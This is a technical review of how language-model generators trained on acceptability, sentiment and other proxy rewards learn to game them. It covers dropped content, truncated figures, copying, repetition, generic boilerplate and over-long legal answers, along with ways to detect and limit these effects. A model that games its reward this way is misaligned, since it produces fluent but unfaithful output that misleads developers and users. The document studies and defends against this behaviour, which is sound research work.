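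Some of these passed the checks and others failed, though Roth and colleagues do not separate the two groups. They describe some of them as reward hacking, including the ungrammatical ones. They had to change the reward repeatedly early on, and two of the rules they added remain in the final version. One requires a rewrite to be within 30 characters of the original's length, which rules out most very short sentences. The other prevents it from beginning or ending with a linking phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" unless the original does.

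Three of the researchers then judged whether rewrites of 41 financial sentences kept the original's sentiment, without knowing which system had written them. The trained generator's rewrites kept it 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a rival method that swaps individual words and 100% for the paraphraser before training. The 100% overstates the original paraphraser's performance, though, because that system had produced a successful rewrite for only 18 of the 41 sentences, and those may have been the easy ones.

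People judged that roughly two in five of the rewrites that had passed every automatic check had a different sentiment from the original. In those cases, the sentiment classifier's changed label may well have been correct. Given a sentence about a company cutting up to ten jobs, the trained generator produced several candidates in which the company would "see success in reducing" the jobs. This wording is good English, but it presents the job losses as an achievement.

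The acceptability check does not fully explain these changes. It gave no extra reward above 0.5, so the generator gained nothing by making text more acceptable than that. The pressure came from the sentiment classifier, which explains the "although" and the "success", and probably the telephone numbers too. The similarity and contradiction checks were meant to protect content, but they let these changes through. Roth and colleagues did not train a version without the acceptability check, which might have produced worse outputs. The experiment does show that a generator optimised for another reward can get around a set of automatic checks in many ways.

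### Six ways to score well and say too little

"Safe conduct." and "Your appointment has changed" are short, safe sentences. A shorter sentence has fewer places for errors, so dropping a difficult clause is often the easiest way to raise the score. If the remaining text is a proper sentence, this is a content gap. There is some evidence that this happens, since Roth and colleagues needed a length rule to stop it, and two of the rewards that Nakamachi and colleagues tested for text simplification led to the output "They are tired." Neither case isolates the effect of an acceptability score.

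Truncation can be a content gap or a scoring error, depending on where the text stops. One of Roth and colleagues' original sentences describes a fall in net sales "to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million". A rewrite counted as successful reads "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59." The generator cut off the end of the last figure, leaving a well-formed sentence with a wrong number, and neither the acceptability check nor the similarity check rejected it.

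Other outputs break off. For a review complaining of unlikable characters, all eight printed candidates from one setting of the trained generator end in "but there is something" or "but there is some". If the scorer passed these, it scored them wrongly.

Copying is unusual because it loses no content. The source is usually well formed, so a copy usually scores well on acceptability, and a similarity reward gives it the maximum score. But the copy fails the task, because the rude comment is still rude or the author is still recognisable. A better acceptability scorer would not help, because the score is already correct about the form and does not depend on the source. Bao and Carpuat's GPT-2, which copied part of each comment and then continued it, had the highest acceptability of their trained generators. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, an exact copy received no reward because it left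 the sentiment classifier's confidence unchanged. Some of the behaviour they recorded was as close to copying as this reward allowed, such as repeating the original sentence with a telephone number attached.

A classifier is wrong to give a high score to text that pointlessly repeats a word or phrase. If whole sentences repeat, each can be acceptable on its own, and the problem is the designer's decision to average their scores. The evidence on repetition is mixed. CoLA-trained classifiers catch crude cases like "elon elon elon", but "high high" spread through the rewrites of Zogaj and colleagues' generator despite an acceptability term and a grammar checker. In one of the diffusion experiments, steering by acceptability also made text less diverse.

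Other rewards can also increase repetition. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a small model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training on a judge's ratings against written criteria. The judge's ratings also did not prevent stray symbols in the stories, including one in the opening sentence. Repetition fell to 7.52 with a different training method, which compared pairs of stories and followed a planned order of training, so reward training does not have to increase repetition.

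An acceptability reward can favour generic text, which is well formed but lacks content specific to the prompt. In the odds formula, a sentence's acceptability score contributes the same factor whatever the prompt. A sentence like "We have experienced a problem with the service" therefore gets the same boost after many different complaints, and the base model gives it a reasonable probability after most of them. The model can learn this sentence once and use it everywhere, whereas each faithful rewrite is useful for only one complaint. This is an argument rather than a finding, and the clearest examples come from other rewards. Roth and colleagues noticed that their generator put the same phrases into many different sentences, but it had learned those phrases from the sentiment classifier. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite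 earlier work in which training too hard on written principles produced boilerplate, and describe generators that claim to have met a criterion ("I have ensured safety") without doing so.

An acceptability classifier should give a low score to text padded with "and and and", so a pass would be a scoring error. But it can correctly give a high score to padding made of well-formed sentences, because it does not measure content. Averaging the score over sentences makes this problem worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives the best demonstration of where this can lead, though it does not involve an acceptability classifier. Sahoo and Shenk trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded only surface features (the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length), regardless of the answer.

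| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 320 questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when the model gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had stopped answering, but as far as the roughly 35 remaining answers show, it had not become worse at law. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The reward kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows, so the model wrote until it was cut off before giving its answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether it also learned to avoid committing to an answer. In either case, a KL penalty with β = 0.02 did not prevent the loss of answers.

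An acceptability score is less dangerous than that reward because it does not directly favour longer text, but it shares the weakness of rewarding form without checking content. Every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's held-out answers passed their check for plausible form, which does not test whether the case exists.

### What happens when a reward model is pushed too far

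These are special cases of over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a stage of training when the measured reward keeps improving while actual quality stalls and then declines.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a generator against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

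> best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
>
> reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, generally reached higher peaks.

Best-of-n moves slowly along this curve. Gao and colleagues calculate its divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four draws and only about 10 for 60,000, the most they tried. But a small divergence can still make outputs less faithful when the scorer consistently prefers the vague version. In the hospital example, best-of-four halved the share of faithful outputs.

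Ordinary noise in the proxy would not make the true reward fall after its peak. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with three times the variance, a quarter of every gain in the proxy would be a gain in the true reward, which would keep rising slowly and indefinitely. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores are less informative. They also compare the fall to what happens when a proxy ignores a relevant feature, which in theory can lead to unlimited losses under some conditions. That comparison fits acceptability scores rather well, because they ignore content entirely.

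More recent experiments show the same divergence between reward and quality. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model on an ordinary reward model's scores. After one pass through the data, its answers had more than doubled in length, and with a correction for length, a judge preferred them to the starting model's answers only 0.1% of the time. When they compressed the reward into the range from 0 to 1, so that very high scores added little extra reward, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 70.8% of the time.

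An acceptability score lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much the generator can gain from extreme scores and is another reason to avoid raw logits. This does not make the reward safe, because the generator can still gain from differences within that range, such as the gap between 0.80 and 0.98 in the hospital example.

Removing one known bias is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a generator directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

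More training data for the reward model helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

> √( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Up to a point a looser limit on K brings better outputs. Beyond roughly ln M, the labels contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's mistakes. Doubling the data raises the useful limit by only about 0.7. They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the predicted dependence on M fitted closely.

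Their labels came from the true reward, so each one carried some information about what the designer wanted. Acceptability labels don't indicate whether a message mentions Thursday, so a million more of them would reduce scoring errors without helping the classifier detect missing content.

### How far a KL penalty and content rewards help

A defender of acceptability rewards can fairly reply that nobody sensible uses one by itself. With a moderate KL penalty, the damage in the hospital example is small: at β = 0.5, the faithful share falls by only six points. A modern generator also writes few unacceptable sentences, so the gap between two scores is often tiny. If the scores were 0.98 and 0.99, the faithful share would still be 78% at β = 0.1. (GRPO can undo this protection by rescaling small differences.)

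Adding a content reward has a larger effect. Suppose a similarity model scores the faithful message 0.90 and the vague one 0.45, and the designer adds this score to the acceptability score with equal weight. The faithful message's total is then 0.27 higher, and at β = 0.1 its share rises to 98%. Its share grows relative to the vague message's as long as similarity has more than 0.4 times the weight of acceptability.

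Both measures have experimental support. When Fu and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, the measured reward fell but the judge's preference for the answers rose. Yu and colleagues' detoxification system, which used both measures, preserved the source's meaning somewhat better than the human rewrites did.

Both measures have to be strong enough, however, and it's easy to misjudge this. The strength of a KL penalty depends not only on its coefficient, β, but also on the scale of the reward and how the divergence is measured. Roth and colleagues used a β of 0.4, twenty times Sahoo and Shenk's 0.02, but their reward went up to 10 and they divided the divergence by the length of the text. If training made every token of a rewrite ten times as likely as before, the penalty would be 0.4 × ln 10, or 0.92, against a possible reward of 10.

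Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the generator closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty counteracts the reward's pressure towards a few outputs but does not remove it, so the penalty needs careful tuning.

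Dymetman's toy experiment shows that a generator can concentrate on a few passing strings if β is too small, even when strings simply pass or fail. The generator writes strings of three symbols from a set of three, and a string passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible strings pass, and in theory training should preserve their relative proportions. But this generator chooses each symbol knowing only the one before it, so it can't represent the rule properly. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. Real language models are far more capable, but they can also easily repeat something safe.

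Content rewards are also proxies. If the similarity model in the hospital example gave the vague message 0.85 because both versions are about a changed appointment, the faithful share at β = 0.1 would be about 52% instead of 98%. Roth and colleagues' generator was subject to two content checks, and people still found that the sentiment had changed in about 41% of its rewrites. Similarity models do not always detect when a rewrite keeps most of a sentence's words but loses the one that mattered.

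It may be more useful to set a target than to guess at β. For a pass-or-fail reward, Dymetman gives the value that would make a chosen share of outputs pass, if the generator could reach the ideal distribution:

> β = 1 / ( ln( μ/(1 − μ) ) − ln( A/(1 − A) ) )

Here μ is the target share and A is the share of the base model's outputs that pass. To reach 90%, β should be about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90% of the time, an acceptability reward is unnecessary, and adding one would put the content at risk for very little benefit.

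## Detecting and limiting the loss of content

A rising acceptability score looks the same whether the generator is repairing broken sentences or leaving out the day of the appointment. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about reward training in general. Developers usually watch the reward and the KL divergence from the base model, but neither shows when quality starts to fall. The divergence can stay small because, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes, a generator can learn a shortcut without changing much else. In the hospital example, training with β = 0.1 halves the share of faithful messages at a divergence of only about 0.39.

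### Plotting the reward against a held-out evaluator

The first check is to score every saved checkpoint with a held-out evaluator and plot the scores against the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the scores flatten or fall, that is a warning sign. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, developers frequently skip this evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint, which can't show where the decline began. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the same comparison to test the design of a reward built from interpretable features such as length, repetition and relevance. It checks whether this reward and a trusted "gold" reward rise together during training.

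An acceptability reward needs one held-out evaluator for form and another for content. The evaluator for form should preferably not be a second CoLA classifier, which may make the same errors as the first. Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small generator to paraphrase questions, using a CoLA-trained scorer for part of the reward. Its paraphrases averaged 0.95 for acceptability, against 0.72 for those of a rival system that searches for good rewordings. But people rated the fluency of the two systems almost the same, at 4.42 and 4.35 on a five-point scale.

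*Keep it Simple* offers a measure of content preservation that is sensitive to missing details. A program hides about 40% of the words in the original, and a model tries to fill them in after reading the rewrite. Human simplifications scored 0.76 on average. Laban and colleagues used this measure as a reward, but it could serve as a held-out evaluator in a system that rewards another kind of similarity.

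### Tracking simple statistics

Some useful statistics cost almost nothing to compute, so a developer can record them for every batch of outputs:

| Statistic | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the source | Steady fall, or rise towards the limit | Dropped content, or padding |
| Repeated four-word sequences in a text | Rise | Looping |
| Variety of words in a text | Fall | Repetitive or very simple text |
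| Identical sentences after different prompts | Rise | Generic replies |
| Names, dates and numbers shared with the source | Fall, or new ones appearing | Vagueness, or invention |
| Similarity to the source | More very low values, or many near 1 | Lost content, or copying |

Human rewrites are a good guide to where the limits should be. *Keep it Simple* allows an output to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as long as its source because 98% of human simplifications fall within that range. It also rejects outputs that mention a person, place or organisation missing from the source. To catch vague outputs, a developer would also need to check for names in the source that are missing from the output.

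If a generator gives every customer the same sentence, such as "We have experienced a problem with the service", measures of repetition within a text cannot detect the problem because the sentence itself contains no repetition. The developer has to compare outputs across prompts.

Average similarity clearly shows a loss of content only if the similarity model scores vague messages well below faithful ones. In the hospital example, suppose the faithful message has a similarity of 0.90 and the vague one 0.45. If the share of faithful messages falls from 80% to 40%, average similarity falls from 0.81 to 0.63, which is easy to notice. If the model instead gives the vague message 0.85, the average falls only from 0.89 to 0.87.

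### Reading the outputs that score highest

Optimisation favours whatever the reward overrates, so exploits tend to collect among the highest-scoring outputs. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a generator trained to write scientific abstracts to a specification. One output was a single short sentence that scored 8 out of 8 because it mentioned the right research area, organism, type of data and so on, and the judge checked each requirement separately. The average reward would not have revealed this, but reading the output would have shown that it was not an abstract.

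It also helps to read outputs with high acceptability scores but low similarity, since these are the most likely to be fluent but empty. If the same opening, ending or stock sentence keeps appearing in responses to unrelated prompts, the generator has probably learned a shortcut to a high reward.

Editing some of these outputs shows which changes affect the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes stress tests that compare how much a score changes when the formatting changes and when the meaning gets worse. For example, a developer could change "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in a hospital message and, separately, remove the final full stop. The wrong day should barely change the acceptability score, but it should clearly lower the total reward, and by more than the missing full stop does. If it doesn't, the content reward is too weak.

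### Asking people about meaning and fluency separately

In *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, Liu and May trained a generator to rewrite text in eleven styles, using a CoLA-trained classifier for the fluency part of the reward. Seven language-technology researchers judged 55 outputs from each of three systems. The table shows their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, beside the classifier's average scores on the full test set.

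| | Meaning, human | Fluency, human | Acceptability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with five examples | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| STEER | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Liu and May's system | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

STEER lost more meaning and Liu and May's system was less fluent, but their averages across the two human ratings were almost identical, at 0.77 and 0.775. A single question about overall quality could easily have hidden this difference. The acceptability scores also put Liu and May's system level with GPT-3.5, although people found GPT-3.5 clearly more fluent. Unlike GPT-3.5, Liu and May's generator was trained on this classifier, so the classifier may overrate its outputs.

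Raters need to see the source when they judge meaning, but not when they judge fluency, because knowing what a sentence should say makes a clumsy version easier to follow. Comparing ratings before and after training shows whether the reward caused the problem, which would appear as lower meaning ratings with stable or higher fluency ratings. Both ratings can also fall together, as they did when Luo and colleagues trained their restaurant-review generator on rewards alone. The content rating dropped from 4.33 to 4.08, and the fluency rating dropped more.

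### SAGA: optimising a grammar signal in Nordic languages

*SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far of whether a grammar signal stays reliable once a generator trains on it. The reward comes from parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure, rather than from an acceptability classifier. Parsers exist for many languages that have few human ratings to train on.

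The generator, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, receives the first four to six tokens of a sentence and writes several continuations. For Danish and Norwegian, the reward of a continuation is

> R = 0.5 + 0.5 · ( 0.5c + 0.3d + 0.2m )

Here c is the share of the continuation's sentences that parse properly, with a main verb, a subject and at least five tokens. The term d measures how deeply nested their structure is, up to a maximum of 1. Lexical diversity, m, is the average share of different words in a sliding window of 20 tokens. A continuation with no valid sentences gets −1. The Icelandic reward is similar but uses a stricter parser, Greynir, which rejects errors of case and agreement. The Danish and Norwegian parser often gives a sentence with an agreement error the same structure as the correct one, so the reward for those languages mostly checks whether clauses are complete.

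For each prompt, the training program pairs the best continuation with a poor one, whose reward is about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. It discards the pair if the rewards differ by less than a threshold, usually 0.15, because a small parser error could reverse the order of such a pair. The generator then learns to prefer the better continuation through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. Diversity can change the Danish reward by at most 0.1, so it can influence which continuation is preferred but never creates a pair by itself.

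Three alarms check every trained model:

- The reward parser's acceptance rate exceeds the quality score from an independent parser, Stanza, by more than 0.20.
- Lexical diversity falls by more than 0.10 from the base model's level.
- More than 15% of the four-word sequences in a continuation are repeats.

In Danish, parse success (the share of continuations with at least one valid sentence) rose from 69.0% to 87.3% after one pass and averaged 96.9% after four. The independent parser's figure rose from 86% to 99% by the second pass, and diversity held steady. With the parser reward alone and no diversity term, parse success fell to 61.0% and diversity fell from 0.903 to 0.831. The gap between the parsers set off the first alarm, but the drop in diversity was too small to set off the second.

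This is unusual reward hacking, since the reward parser's own acceptance rate fell. A separate experiment that removed the diversity term from the four-pass recipe looked more like typical reward hacking. Parse success was 98.5%, but perplexity rose from 19.8 to 32.5 and the gap between the parsers reached 0.22. The two results differ so much that the diversity term's exact effect is uncertain, although both versions set off an alarm.

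Icelandic was the harder test because the independent parser was trained on prose from the 10th to 18th centuries, so the gap was far above 0.20 even for the base model. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore flagged a model if, compared with the base model, the reward parser accepted more of its output and the independent parser accepted less.

| | Reward parser | Independent parser |
|---|---|---|
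| Base model | 70.4% | 75.8% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 59.7% | 76.5% |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| sDPO | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| SAGA, one pass | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| SAGA, two passes | 85.4% | 72.0% |

GRPO and sDPO, a version of DPO that weights pairs by score, generate and score new text at every training step. Both triggered the Icelandic alarm, while one pass of SAGA improved both the independent parser's figure and diversity. A second pass lowered the parser's figure to about sDPO's level but slightly increased diversity. Stopping after one pass therefore seems to have mattered as much as the design of the reward.

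The Icelandic success is also less certain than it looks in the table. With 400 prompts, each figure from the independent parser has a margin of error of about four points, so GRPO's one-point fall could be chance. SAGA's gain averaged 3.3 points over three runs. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also used the independent parser to choose the Icelandic settings, so it was not fully held out. When they varied the filter's threshold, two of the five filtered versions scored below the base model on the independent parser, and a version with no filter scored highest, at 80.8%.

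Native speakers also compared continuations of the same prompt. Icelandic raters preferred SAGA's in 83 of 129 judgements (64%), or 80% excluding ties. They rated its fluency half a point higher on a five-point scale, but its grammar only 0.01 higher. Danish raters preferred SAGA's in 69% of judgements, excluding ties, and rated both its fluency and its grammar higher. Norwegian raters, who judged a different base model, had no clear preference.

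Raters judged which continuation was better and how grammatical and fluent each one was, but not whether it was true or informative. They also couldn't judge faithfulness to a source, because the generator was given only a few opening words, which can lead almost anywhere. The generator could have moved towards safe, empty statements without any of these ratings showing it.

The only evidence on content comes from a reading-comprehension test in Icelandic. The model did worse on this test after SAGA training, although it did better than the base model with both parsers and with native speakers. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 24.5% to 14.3%, and a measure that gives credit for partial overlap fell from 46.6 to 38.6. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues describe this as a drawback of training for grammar. Some of the fall may come from the form of the answers,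 because the trained model tends to write more words and both measures penalise extra ones.

### Limiting how much acceptability can earn

Most of the evidence on remedies, except for gates, comes from other rewards. The paraphrasing system of Siddique and colleagues gives no fluency reward to a rewrite with an acceptability score below 0.3. It also requires a similarity between 0.3 and 0.98, with the upper limit ruling out copies. People rated its paraphrases above those of two rival systems for both fluency and similarity, but Siddique and colleagues did not test a version without the gates, so the gates' contribution is unknown.

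Even with a minimum score, a generator can trade content for acceptability above that minimum. Siddique and colleagues weight similarity at 0.4 and acceptability at 0.3, so raising the acceptability score from 0.30 to 0.95 makes up for a loss of 0.49 in similarity. Capping the fluency reward prevents this. *Keep it Simple* gives full marks for fluency once a language model assigns the rewrite the same per-word probability as the original, and nothing extra beyond that. The same idea could work with an acceptability score. If the informal hospital message scored 0.75, its faithful and vague rewrites would both earn full marks, and the reward would no longer favour the vague one. However, a badly written source would set a low standard.

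When there is no source to set the cap, experiments can find it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that trains several generators without a KL penalty and finds, for each, the level above which the reward stops agreeing with a trusted evaluator. The final training run then aims for the lowest of these levels while staying close to the base model. This requires a trusted evaluator and several training runs that deliberately over-optimize the reward. The experiments used a reward from a language model, not an acceptability score.

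Bounded shaping replaces the sharp cap with a curve. Fu and colleagues use

> shaped reward = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r − r_ref ) ) )

where r is the output's reward and r_ref is the reward of a reference answer. The curve is steepest where training starts and flattens as the output improves. The details matter a great deal. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average left the generator with a 0% win rate against its starting point, compared with 70.8% for the curve. One likely reason is that the clipping range moves upwards with the rewards.

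Shaping would probably help an acceptability reward less, because the score already lies between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues also found that shaping helped less with GRPO than with algorithms that train a second network to predict future reward.

### Staying close to the base model and stopping early

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, Ramamurthy et al. (2022) measured what a KL penalty prevents and what its drawbacks are. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward.

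| | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Reward training with a KL penalty | 0.605 | 33.5 |
| Reward training without it | 0.859 | 37.6 |

The paper describes the result without the penalty as reward hacking. A developer could easily overlook the change, because perplexity rose by only about 17% without the penalty, and ordinary training on examples also raised it, to 35.5. The penalty kept perplexity down but removed about two thirds of the gain in sentiment.

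A KL penalty also keeps the generator close to its base model even when that model is bad at the task. Ramamurthy and colleagues saw the effect on two tasks that the base model could hardly do: writing a sentence from a set of words and describing part of a table. The trained generator repeated parts of its input. They reduced the copying by first training the model on human examples and measuring the penalty from that improved model. The same precaution makes sense with an acceptability reward, because a well-formed copy gets a high score.

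Early stopping takes little effort if the developer has a good signal for when to stop. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when their shaped reward levels off, since their generator was still doing well at that point. SAGA's results are a reason not to rely on the reward alone. Results for Danish kept improving for four passes, whereas those for Icelandic were best after one, and choosing the number of passes depended on the independent parser. An acceptability reward may level off almost at once, because most outputs of a modern generator already score highly.

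Zogaj and colleagues, who used an acceptability reward, chose a checkpoint from before "high high" had spread through the rewrites. Liu and May, who also used one, stopped training when the style score on new texts began to fall. Style was one of their rewards, so this rule could leave a loss of meaning undetected, and they still found repetition and invented content in some outputs.

### Using several scorers and retraining them

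*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models, so an output must score well with more than one of them. Fu and colleagues tested a variant that needs less compute because it averages the models' parameters into a single model. A generator trained with this averaged model won 60.7% of comparisons with the starting generator, against 0.1% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. They also cite evidence that an ensemble fails where its members make the same mistakes.

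Acceptability scorers are small enough that several can run at once, but retraining the same encoder on CoLA would add little variety. Using different encoders and labelled machine-written sentences should help more, though not with missing content.

Retraining deals with errors that appear only once the generator has found them. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish original paragraphs from the generator's outputs, and retrain it whenever 2,000 new examples have accumulated. They added the classifier because a generator can exploit a fixed language model, for instance by changing capital letters. However, this method treats every output as a bad example, even a perfect one. For an acceptability scorer, human labels on a sample of recent outputs would be better, though more expensive.

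*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated retraining on new feedback reduces over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. A generator that had already over-optimised often failed to recover. Restarting from the base model each round was more reliable but limited how far the generator could improve. It is therefore safer to begin retraining early than to wait until the outputs are visibly bad.

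*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses one model to search for outputs that exploit the reward model, and an "auditor" that learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. During the real training run, the auditor reduces the reward of suspicious outputs. With an acceptability scorer, this might catch broken sentences that score well, but not vague sentences whose high scores are correct.

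### Rewarding content

Liu and May tested how to balance a content reward against a CoLA-trained scorer. They started with the plain product of the style, similarity and acceptability scores. Training raised this product but severely reduced similarity. They traced the problem to their training pairs, in which the preferred output could have a higher product but lower similarity than the rejected one. A generator trained on many such pairs learns to preserve less of the meaning.

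Their remedy was to count these reversed pairs for each property and adjust the exponents in

> reward = style^a · similarity^b · acceptability^c

before each round of training. A larger exponent makes a property count for more, so fewer pairs go against it. With this adjustment, similarity held up, acceptability fell slightly, and the product ended a little lower than without it. On the easier task of making text more or less formal, the adjustment made little difference. Counting reversed pairs costs almost nothing, and it can warn of a loss of meaning before training begins.

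A content reward can also make training harder. When Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues added a fidelity term to SAGA's reward, the independent parser's figure for Icelandic fell to 69.0%, below the base model's 75.8%, and no Norwegian pairs were left to train on.
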